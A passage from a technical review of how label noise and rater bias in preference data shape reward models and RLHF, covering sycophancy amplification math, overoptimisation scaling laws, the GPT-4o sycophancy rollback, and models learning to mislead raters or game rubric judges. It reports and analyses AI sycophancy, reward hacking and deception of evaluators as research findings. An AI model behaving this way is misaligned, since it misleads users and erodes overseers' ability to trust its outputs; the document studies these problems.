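Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, swapping the smallest-margin pairs changed 40% of test rankings, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the largest-margin pairs changed 23%.

Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. This is surprising because, under the loss formula, a wrong label on a clear pair causes a larger correction than one on a close call. Wu does not specify how the margins used to sort the pairs were measured, which makes the result harder to interpret. The finding comes from one dataset and needs replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

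Label errors are hard to detect on close calls, where two responses are nearly equal. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a training method that can identify and reverse suspect labels. In simulations, the method reversed between 27% and 85% of flipped labels, depending on how clear-cut the pairs were, and 98% to 99% of the labels it reversed were wrong. None of the methods compared in the paper could undo flips on close calls. Raters are also more likely to err on close calls, so real errors are probably concentrated in the pairs where they are hardest to detect.

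### When the scores keep rising

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so if random flips only shrank the margins between them, it would select the same responses as before. Wu tested this with 200 prompts from HH-RLHF and 64 candidate responses to each. The corrupted reward models selected a response to each prompt, and the model trained on unswapped labels scored the selections.

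Best-of-N raised the judged score by 0.335 when the clean model chose the responses. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption, choosing by reward was no better than choosing at random. Corruption had therefore changed the rankings as well as the margins. With finite data, a weaker signal lets chance patterns and tendencies such as the preference for length influence the model more.

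Every corrupted model, including the one trained on pure noise, still gave higher top scores as N grew. The highest of 64 scores will on average exceed the highest of 8 whatever the scores measure, so a rising proxy reward is no evidence that selection is working. The experiment's measure of quality is limited, because the judging model was trained on HH-RLHF's own labels and would share any systematic error in them.

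### Skewed pairs and skewed preferences

Researchers usually cannot observe b in real data, but they can look for features that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always picking the longer response matches 57.1% of human labels in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference dataset. A longer answer may also be more complete, so this skew does not prove that the labels are wrong.

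In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness from quality. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions, exaggerating the feature while keeping the rest of the content. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then had the exaggerated answer rewritten to remove the feature, so that both versions contained any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

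The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time, and least on structure, about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. The commercial judges stood out on sycophancy, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If a developer uses such a judge to label preference pairs, the next reward model can learn to give flattering answers extra reward.

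All four reward models had trained on the Skywork dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Even this smaller skew can explain a strong preference for jargon. A 54.4% preference corresponds to log-odds of 0.18. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that has learned a bonus of 0.18 for jargon will score the jargon version higher every time, rather than 54.4% of the time.

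This account of how mild skews in the labels become strong preferences in a reward model is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The largest skew in the training data was for structure, where the models agreed best with people. Chosen and rejected responses also differ in many ways besides the feature under study. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse made the reward models favour it less often, which shows that labels can shift these preferences but does not prove that the original labels created them.

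### Before and after training on one dataset

Comparing reward models trained with and without a particular dataset gives a better view of what that dataset teaches. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 tagged the HH-RLHF texts for 19 features. Two were "target features", helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted the model to learn. The other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model might learn by accident.

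The researchers then estimated how many points of reward were associated with each feature when the others were held constant, which they call its feature imprint. After training on HH-RLHF, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model therefore learned to reward harmlessness, as intended, and its unintended preference for eloquence weakened but remained, even though other studies have found many doubtful labels in the dataset.

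A second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs on which the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. It was 43% before training on HH-RLHF and 26% afterwards. On 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the human label before training but not afterwards.

Some of the resistance that Revel and colleagues treat as a failure may be desirable, since a perfect reward model would resist every mislabelled pair. Where both reward models disagreed with the human label, GPT-4's tags supported the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both agreed with it. This doesn't establish which labels were wrong, because GPT-4 may share biases with the reward models and its tags favoured neither response in 73% of pairs. But it does mean that fitting the labels more closely would not necessarily improve the reward model.

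For the third measure, alignment robustness, another language model changed the tone of 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the rejected response rose by 13%. The effect is modest, but it shows that the reward model has some sensitivity to tone even when Revel and colleagues found no change in helpfulness or harmlessness.

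### A systematic shift that did little harm

One experiment seems to contradict the claim that systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons graded on a seven-point scale, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted some of the grades, either by moving each one a step up or down, which they call systematic shift noise, or by replacing it with a random grade. The table gives average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The model trained on clean grades scored 0.843.

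| Grades corrupted | One-step shift | Random grade |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Shifting every grade did no measurable harm. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to their method, which they think absorbs systematic biases because it learns where the boundaries between grades lie.

A simpler explanation is the design of the test. Each shift was equally likely to go up or down, whatever the responses contained, so the errors were random by the definitions used here and largely averaged out. A one-step shift also cannot reverse the winner, since it can turn a +1 into a tie or a +2 but not into a −1. A random grade reverses the winner three times in seven, so replacing half the grades with random ones reverses about 21% of the comparisons that had a winner.

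Whether a rating error favors some responses over others matters more than whether it is consistent. If a rater marks every response one point too high, comparing two of those ratings cancels the error. But a rater who moves the grade one step towards the longer response whenever the lengths differ creates a bonus for length that averaging does not remove. The experiment did not test this second kind of error.

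Even errors linked to a feature can sometimes balance out. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* concentrated label flips on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features followed a Gaussian distribution, which is symmetrical, the direction of the learned preference did not change, just as it does not under random flips. Real features such as length are often skewed, so developers cannot count on the errors balancing out.

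### Without a separate reward model

Under DPO, the policy itself absorbs the errors, because its implied rewards replace the reward model's scores. Random flips affect the policy much as they affect a reward model. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves for a simplified data distribution that DPO can remain accurate at flip rates approaching 50%, if the preferred and rejected cases are well separated and there are enough examples. When the two cases are poorly separated, the required number of examples grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as in the flip derivation.

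Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two behaviours from an Anthropic evaluation dataset. They measured separation as the distance between the model's average internal representations of the two kinds of example. Accuracy withstood a higher rate of flipped labels for the behaviour with a separation of 18.3 than for the one with a separation of 5.1, where it soon began to fall almost linearly towards chance.

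A shared bonus also passes through DPO unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues show this by substituting the policy's implied reward into their biased formula, where the normalising constant still cancels but the bonus remains. They tested the effect by adding signatures to responses from UltraFeedback, using first names associated with a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters, who gave the favoured names an average bonus of about 1.0, then voted on the pairs. A bonus of that size would lead a rater to choose the favoured name 73% of the time when the responses were otherwise equal. The policy used both kinds of name equally often before DPO, and used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

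## How optimisation enlarges a bias in the reward

In the experiment with signatures, training copied the simulated raters' preference for the favoured names and enlarged it. Shapira and colleagues work out when training enlarges a bias, using sycophancy as their example. They define sycophancy narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user's message states or implies, which excludes mistakes the model would make anyway.

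### A worked example

The analysis first takes the reward as fixed and asks what optimisation does with it. With k standing for 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimisation pressure, the exact solution given earlier becomes

π_k(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(k·r(x, y)) / Z_k(x)

The normalising constant Z_k(x) is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting policy's responses.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says it probably does. The starting policy agrees in 20% of its responses and corrects the user in the other 80%. The reward model gives every agreeing response one point more than every correcting response, and nothing else affects the score. At k = 1, the agreeing responses have a combined weight of 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 against 0.8 for the corrections, so agreement rises to 0.54 / 1.34, or about 40%. At k = 3, agreement reaches 83%.

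If a reward model scores agreement with the user above correction, best-of-N sampling returns a correction only when all N samples are corrections. If each sample independently has an 80% chance of being a correction, then with N = 16 the user sees agreement with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%.

| Optimisation | Agreement if it is worth 1 point | Agreement if it is worth 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
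| None | 20% | 20% |
| Pressure 1 | 40% | 22% |
| Pressure 3 | 83% | 25% |
| Best of 4 | 59% | 59% |
| Best of 16 | 97% | 97% |

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the bonus makes no difference. This is an extreme case, because real reward models also respond to many other features, which would often outweigh a small bonus for agreement.

### The covariance theorem

The general result covers any measurable behaviour g, such as agreement, which is 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it does not. Optimisation changes the average of g by

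Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z_k

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses to the prompt. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have a higher exponentiated reward. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z_k

Here p is the behaviour's starting share, m₁ is the average of e^(k·r) among responses that show it, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. In the example at k = 1, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34 ≈ 0.20, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

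Because of the factor p(1 − p), optimisation cannot make a policy start agreeing if it never agreed before, however large the bonus. If the policy initially agrees in 0.1% of responses, a one-point bonus at pressure 3 raises agreement to only about 2%. This protection may be weaker in practice, because the theorem treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning to agree on one prompt could make it agree on another where it never did before.

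Under weak pressure, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, so the change is roughly k · Cov(g, r). The direction of the change then depends only on whether agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. In the example, at k = 0.1, this approximation gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the exact 1.65.

For best-of-N, the change is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is again the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. This version is exact if ties are rare. It does not depend on a training algorithm reaching its optimum, because best-of-N involves no training.

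Under strong pressure, the type of response with the higher mean reward can become less common, because exponentiation gives great weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score very highly. If 1% of corrections score 4, agreement still has the higher mean, 1 against 0.04, and at pressure 1 its share of responses rises from 20% to 31%. But at pressure 2 its share falls to 6%, because the rare high-scoring corrections receive most of the weight. Strong pressure can likewise increase false agreement under a reward that favours correction on average, if a few agreeing responses score extremely well.

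### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation amplifies a gap in the reward but does not create one. To trace the gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting response. Comparing two agreeing responses says nothing directly about how agreement should score against correction. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average, over such pairs, of

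log(P(raters choose agreement) / P(raters choose correction))

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and there is unlimited data, this statistic equals the mean gap in the learned reward.

The statistic averages log-odds rather than probabilities, which can change the answer. Suppose raters choose agreement with probability 0.6 in 90% of mixed pairs and 0.01 in the other 10%, perhaps because one agreeing response in ten is outrageous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the statistic is

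0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

so the learned reward favours correction on average, even though the raters usually preferred agreement.

This exception matters little in practice, because optimisation quickly makes the outrageous responses rarer, while the mildly agreeable ones still outscore every correction. If agreement starts at 20%, it falls only until the pressure reaches about 0.1. At pressure 1 it has risen to 25%, and best-of-16 selects an agreeing response about 96% of the time.

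The link between the statistic and the gap can also fail if no set of scores fits the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the raters' preferences form a cycle. The statistic is +0.32, but the learned mean gap is −0.07. They prove that the statistic still has the same sign as the gap if it is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For example, if all choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, a statistic above 0.22 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. A value of 0.22 corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time on every mixed pair.

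A statistic can be positive even when raters favour neither side of a debate, because they may prefer agreement both with users who believe a claim and with users who deny it. A dataset that represents both sides equally can therefore still teach a reward model to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions contribute, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. They conjecture this but do not test it.

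### Testing the prediction

The theory assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real systems meet none of these conditions, so Shapira and colleagues checked whether the predicted gaps and drift appear in practice.

One experiment used factual questions from SycophancyEval in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to correct any error. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that supported the user had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all three, so the larger models were not clearly less biased.

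On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward favoured correction, so more optimisation should make a model less sycophantic. The researchers tested both predictions by drawing fresh responses from a separate model and applying best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

Part of this result follows from the mathematics, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the responses. But the experiment also showed that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses predicted the drift in another model's ordinary responses, which the mathematics does not guarantee. A version of that second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers used an existing PPO version instead of training one on the rewards they had measured.

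The instructions used to generate the responses also create a confound, because a model told to support the user may write in a warmer or more assertive style. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap may be a preference for style rather than for agreement.

### Other biases and other starting points

Formatting is easier to measure than agreement. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed pairs containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted response was always preferred. After they added list pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset, the reward model preferred the response with a list in 77.5% of comparisons between otherwise identical responses, up from 51%.

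They then used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists for best-of-N sampling. Between N = 1 and N = 256, the share of responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares rose, as the theory predicts, but only modestly. They would have approached 100% if format alone had decided the score, so the other qualities in a real reward can greatly dilute a bias.

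Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that used little bold text and compared three training methods, each with the same number of queries to the reward model:

| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO in one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

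In each round of multi-round DPO, the policy generates new responses, the reward model labels them, and the latest policy becomes the new reference. The exact solution suggests that the bias grows partly because each round multiplies the odds again, so three rounds at pressure 1 have the same effect as one round at pressure 3. In the muscle example, agreement would rise from 20% to 40%, then 65%, then 83%. The KL penalty in each round limits only the distance from the previous round's policy, not from the original one.

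In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) test more closely whether a behaviour grows only if the reward favours it. They trained two small reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, on preferences supplied by larger reward models, adjusting the amount of training data so that both reached 79.8% accuracy. They then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each reward model, and asked the policies about ordinary facts and about studies, laws and companies that do not exist.

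| Policy | Trained against | Invents details about non-existent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Neither | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Neither | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model favoured confident detail, and the Llama reward model favoured advice on how to look things up. Training against them therefore produced nearly opposite habits, even though the two reward models had the same accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which behaviour training will amplify.

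Sycophancy did not grow in this experiment. Both reward models gave similar scores to responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion and responses that did not. After training, the policies' tendency to follow such suggestions had changed by at most 9 percentage points. The covariance condition predicts little change when the difference in scores is this small. The larger reward models scored the sycophantic responses much lower, so a more accurate reward could have reduced the behaviour. These biases arose even though the larger models had supplied every label, which suggests that a small reward model can acquire a bias without any label errors.

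Sycophancy also depends on the model's behaviour before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models from five families at different stages of training. Every model with only pretraining already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But these models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training gave way to such objections more often than the pretrained model it came from. Deference to a claim therefore exists before preference training, which can amplify it. Giving way to an objection seems to arise after pretraining, though not necessarily from the preference labels, since supervised fine-tuning comes before preference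 training.

### Overoptimisation

If a reward is wrong only about a few rare responses, moderate optimisation can help before stronger optimisation does harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Two each make up 49% of the starting policy's output and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third makes up 2% and has a true quality of 0.4, but the reward model scores it highest. The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly, so it looks informative when tested on ordinary output.

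With these numbers, the average true quality rises from 0.74 for a single sample to 0.84 for the best of four, because the good response usually beats the mediocre one. The average falls to 0.76 with 16 samples and 0.40 with 256, because 256 samples almost certainly include the rare bad response. The average proxy reward rises throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured curves of this kind at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller proxy models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

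best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training pairs delayed or reduced the fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to the proxy's mistakes on responses unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise alone would not produce this fall. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, 80% of each gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. The true reward then grows more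 slowly than the proxy but never falls.

The experiment leaves out label errors. The gold model labelled every pair according to its own scores, so every label was correct by its standard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people really want is a second source of overoptimisation. Systematic rater errors are one such mismatch. A gold model that had learned the raters' bias would give high scores to biased responses, and its score could keep rising while their quality fell.

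Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. On a harder medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

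But the true reward does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work on sampling methods in which the true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold reward, which levelled off but barely declined. They credit the KL penalty with preventing a larger decline. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty acted like stopping early, limiting the damage without raising the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy.

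Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses also helps slow overoptimisation, though each round brings a smaller gain, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Retraining can correct the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar responses, but if the raters share a bias, the new labels will contain it too.

More labels raise the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the best possible gain grows roughly as

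√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise: once K exceeds roughly log M, extra pressure has no further information to draw on. In experiments with best-of-N and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, the peak gain followed this pattern, even when random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not test errors that favour a particular kind of response.

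### A minimal penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose to remove the amplification by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. For a given prompt, the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level is

λ = max(0, log(m₁ / m₀) / k)

In the muscle example, the penalty is exactly one point at any pressure, which cancels the bonus and leaves agreement at 20%. In the case with a few very high-scoring corrections, the penalty is 0.57 at pressure 1 and zero at pressure 2, where agreement falls without one. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It doesn't reduce the sycophancy already present in the starting policy.

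Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This version holds agreement steady only on average, so agreement can still rise on some prompts. They did not train a model with either version. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

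Applying the penalty also requires detecting when the user's belief is false and the response endorses it. Agreement can be hard to detect when a response never states it explicitly but mentions only the evidence for the user's belief. If the detector misses such responses, they keep their full bonus while open agreement loses it, and training can then shift the policy towards this undetected form of agreement.

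## When a model learns to win over its raters

A rater's error rate is an average over the responses the rater sees. Training changes those responses, so the error rate can rise even if the rater would judge each response the same way as before.

Suppose raters approve 10% of wrong answers that contain a visible slip and 60% of wrong answers that have tidy working. If 20% of the starting policy's wrong answers are tidy, the raters' false-positive rate is

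0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

If the reward equals the chance of approval, a tidy wrong answer scores 0.5 higher than an untidy one. By the exact solution given earlier, training with β = 0.18 multiplies the odds of tidy against untidy by about 16, so 80% of the wrong answers are now tidy. The false-positive rate becomes

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50

A developer who measured 20% before training and relied on that figure afterwards would be wrong by 30 points.

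Wrong answers can also become harder to catch simply because the model is better. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes a verifier with no reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. The stronger models had not been trained against the verifier, so their mistakes were presumably just subtler.

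### Raters with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with human raters, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The raters, 35 readers for QuALITY and 10 student programmers for APPS, earned more for correct verdicts.

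For QuALITY, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that raters relied on two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

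| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The raters were no less careful with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. With the task-specific reward, their overall error rate on QuALITY rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing.

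Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the change. The comparison is harder to interpret for QuALITY, because this reward did not depend on the argument, and raters often found the arguments too weak to settle the question.

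### A disputed experiment

In the ICLR blogpost *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll doubt that we can learn much about ordinary RLHF from these results. Their critique draws on the experiment's code. In the QuALITY runs, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. The policy saw a passage cut to fewer than 500 tokens. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a policy can do little to raise its reward except argue better for a guess. In the critics' reproduction, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

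They then repeated the QuALITY run with the general reward model, this time giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run.

The critique attributes the original failure entirely to the missing text, but its newer model or new prompts must explain part of the difference between its results and the original ones. When the critics removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

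According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because realistic human evaluation has the same limits. The critics object that the original paper never mentions this choice. An appendix does leave the passage out of the reward models' listed inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

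The critics did not repeat the human study, the task-specific run or the programming run, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a limit of 384 tokens may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. These are milder faults than hiding the passage, so the programming result is probably the most informative of the three. The critics also do not challenge the finding that raters approved more wrong answers after training. It is still unclear how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

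### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably made matters worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Such clicks can be poor labels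 for quality even when they accurately record what users liked.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users also seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they depend partly on the same kind of label as the new reward, and extra agreeableness would tend to improve their results. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

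Neither statement gives figures, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs-up signal. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives figures for a research model. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Satisfaction and evasive language rose together, but these figures don't show that evaluators preferred the evasive answers.

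### Judges with a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers can have a model judge each response against a rubric of weighted criteria written for that prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tracked such a judge's errors through training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different developers served as a reference panel and were not used in training.

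Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

wrong share = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Wrong share, medical | Wrong share, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

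With larger Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the wrong share under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited criteria in 10.3% of its medical judgements and 19.8% of its science judgements. These are shares of all judgements, so they are not a baseline for the table, which covers only new credits. *Rubric Dropout* measures the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, a measure closer to the pre-training one.

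A rising wrong share could also mean that real improvements are running out. If a policy gains 60 correct credits and 40 wrong ones in an early period, then 20 correct and 40 wrong in a later one, the wrong share rises from 40% to 67% although the number of new errors is the same. But other results show that wrong credits did accumulate under the weak judge. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

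Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit and found three causes, all about equally common. The judge credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, credited content that the response never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also stayed stable during training, so training the policy led to more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds.

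The weak judge's scores did not indicate that training should stop, but a measure that needs no outside judge did better. The researchers let the policy see the rubric while answering, then calculated how probable the same answers were under the policy without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of when that score peaked.

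A better judge does not fix a poor rubric. After training with the strong medical judge, panel models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original policy on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so the judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer.

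These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel is made up of models. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agreed with one another.

### Which biases a policy finds

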